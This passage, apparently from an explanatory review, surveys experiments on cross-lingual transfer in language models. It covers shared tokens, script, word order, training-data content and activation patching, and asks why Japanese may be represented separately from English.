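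Reversal is a better stand-in for Japanese than it may seem because, like Japanese, it puts objects before verbs, adpositions after nouns and relative clauses before nouns. However, it also puts the subject last, which Japanese doesn't normally do. With a milder reordering that gave English the syntax of French, adding a new script lowered scores by only another 1 to 6 points. But French isn't verb-final, so the result is little evidence about verb-final order.

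These experiments used older models that fill in missing words. Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, trained 24 small models that predict the next token, each on English and one other language. They removed shared vocabulary by giving every token in the second language a new number, which leaves the text and its division into tokens unchanged. The models then learned sentence inference in English only:

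| Second language | Accuracy with normal shared tokens | Accuracy with no shared tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6% | 42.7% |
| German | 69.4% | 35.0% |
| Chinese | 63.3% | 36.4% |
| Turkish | 49.5% | 37.8% |

In Kallini and colleagues' experiments, removing shared tokens nearly eliminates transfer, even for Spanish, whose word order is close to that of English. This conflicts with the findings of K and colleagues, who also removed all overlap. The two studies differ in model type, data and training, so the reason for the conflict is unclear. However, current chat models are closer to those Kallini and colleagues used.

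Languages with different scripts can still share tokens, though. Chinese transfers better than Turkish in this experiment, although Turkish uses the Latin alphabet. Many of the tokens that mean the same in English and Chinese are English words that appear in Chinese text. When the two languages shared only the half of their common tokens with the most similar meanings, accuracy in Chinese was still 60.4%. Japanese text also contains digits and English words, which could aid transfer in the same way.

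### When language predicts the facts

In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of why a model would separate languages at all. They trained models with about 2 million parameters on facts about invented people, such as where and when they were born, written in two artificial languages. Each language is a set of sentence templates made of random words, with slots for a name and a city or year. Some facts appear in both languages and the rest in only one. The researchers tested whether a model could complete the single-language facts in the other language.

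All the models recalled over 99% of facts in the original language. In the other language, recall ranged from 40% to 100%. To see what distinguished the successful models, Blum and colleagues compared the hidden states X and Y for the same fact in two languages:

unification = average of [ sim(X, Y) / sim(X, X) ]

The score divides the average cosine similarity between languages by the average similarity between different phrasings within one language. If these are 0.6 and 0.9, the score is 0.67. A score of 1 means that changing the language makes no more difference than rephrasing the sentence. Across models, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with recall in the other language. That doesn't prove that unification causes recall, because both also increase with the share of facts that appear in both languages.

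The stronger evidence comes from two changes to the training data. In one experiment, Blum and colleagues changed how well the language predicts the answer by adding the same new facts in two versions. One version made each city and year equally common in both languages, and the other increased the existing imbalance. Recall across languages was consistently worse with the greater imbalance, even though neither version added translated facts.

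The other experiment varied how easy the languages were to tell apart. The models read the text one character at a time, with either both languages in lower case or one in capitals. Capitals work much like a second script, since the words are the same but the characters differ. Recall across languages was better when both were in lower case.

Blum and colleagues attribute both results to what a model learns first. If a single token identifies the language, and the language helps predict the city, the model uses this shortcut before it has learned the individual facts. The language signal persists in the hidden states after it is no longer needed. In the successful models, hidden states for the same fact became similar across languages early in training.

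By this account, Japanese would tend towards separate representations because kana make it identifiable almost immediately, and because Japanese text mentions Tokyo and Japanese names far more often than English text does. Neither condition depends on grammar. The separation would also vary by subject, with less separation for facts that are equally common in both languages. One of Blum and colleagues' models shows this kind of split, with perfect recall across languages for years but not for cities.

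The experiment leaves out much of what makes Japanese difficult. Its languages have no grammar, and cities have the same spelling in both, whereas a real model has to learn that 東京 and *Tokyo* are the same place. Results from real models are mixed. Blum and colleagues tested whether the vocabulary two languages share predicts how consistently four recent models answer factual questions in both. Shared vocabulary explains 33% of the variation when the source language is English, 46% when it is Korean, and 0.03% when it is Japanese. Japanese may share too little vocabulary with most of the other languages for differences in overlap to matter, but the result does not support shared vocabulary as the explanation for Japanese.

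### More Japanese text

If Japanese is separate because models see too little of it, more Japanese text should reduce the separation. In the artificial languages, ten times as many facts or ten times as much training didn't improve recall across languages, while a greater variety of sentences did. The content of the text also matters. Deshpande and colleagues paired each of their four languages with a version of it in a new script, then took the text for each pair from either the same kind of source or different ones, such as Wikipedia and general web pages. Averaged over the four languages, different sources made transfer worse by 2 to 17 points, depending on the task, with the same amount of text.

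深澤 also compared circuits in the versions of Gemma-2-2b with and without extra Japanese training. After fine-tuning both to sort posts into 107 online communities, 深澤 used activation patching to find which parts of each model affect the decision. For pairs of similar posts from different communities, 深澤 copied the last-token output of one attention or MLP block at a time from one post's run to the other's.

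In the version with extra training, 28 of the model's 52 blocks had a noticeable effect, and they were spread over all depths. In the other version, only 13 of the 52 did, all in layers 16 to 25. The early and middle layers accounted for 42% of the total effect with extra training and 4% without it. The two versions were about equally accurate, so the extra training seems to have changed how the model reaches its answer more than it changed its accuracy.

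However, the circuits are far from complete. The blocks alone kept only about a tenth of each model's accuracy, and removing them lowered accuracy by less than a tenth. The study also covers only one task and one pair of models, and it has no English version of the test. A Japanese circuit that begins in earlier layers could be more separate from English or share more with it. Sakajo and colleagues compared the two languages before and after extra Japanese training, but their tree measure ignores any offset between the languages.

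### Which causes have experimental support

Evidence of a causal role is most consistent for word order and the content of the training text, because transfer fell whenever researchers changed either one substantially. There is also causal evidence for script, but its effect ranges from negligible to severe depending on the model and on what else differs. Changing both script and word order, the closest match to Japanese, reduced transfer more than their separate effects would suggest.

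These experiments mostly measure transfer, though, and transfer can be poor even without separate channels. A model could fail to apply an English skill in Japanese because it has separate units for the two languages, or because it never learned Japanese well enough. Three of the studies link changes in the training data to the models' representations. Deshpande and colleagues found that the input vectors of matching tokens corresponded less well when word order changed along with script. Kallini and colleagues found that hidden states in a middle layer reflected shared meanings much more weakly when the languages shared no tokens. Blum and colleagues found more separation by language when the languages were easier to tell apart or predicted the facts better, but the languages they used have no grammar.

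Separation correlates with overall typological distance, and languages also group by training resources, but neither factor has been shown to be a cause. No training experiment covered here tests whether particles, dropped subjects or the amount of Japanese text separate Japanese from English. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on English and Japanese, with the Japanese in its normal script, in accurate romanization, or reordered to follow English word order. It would then measure which version brings the two languages' hidden states and circuits closest together.
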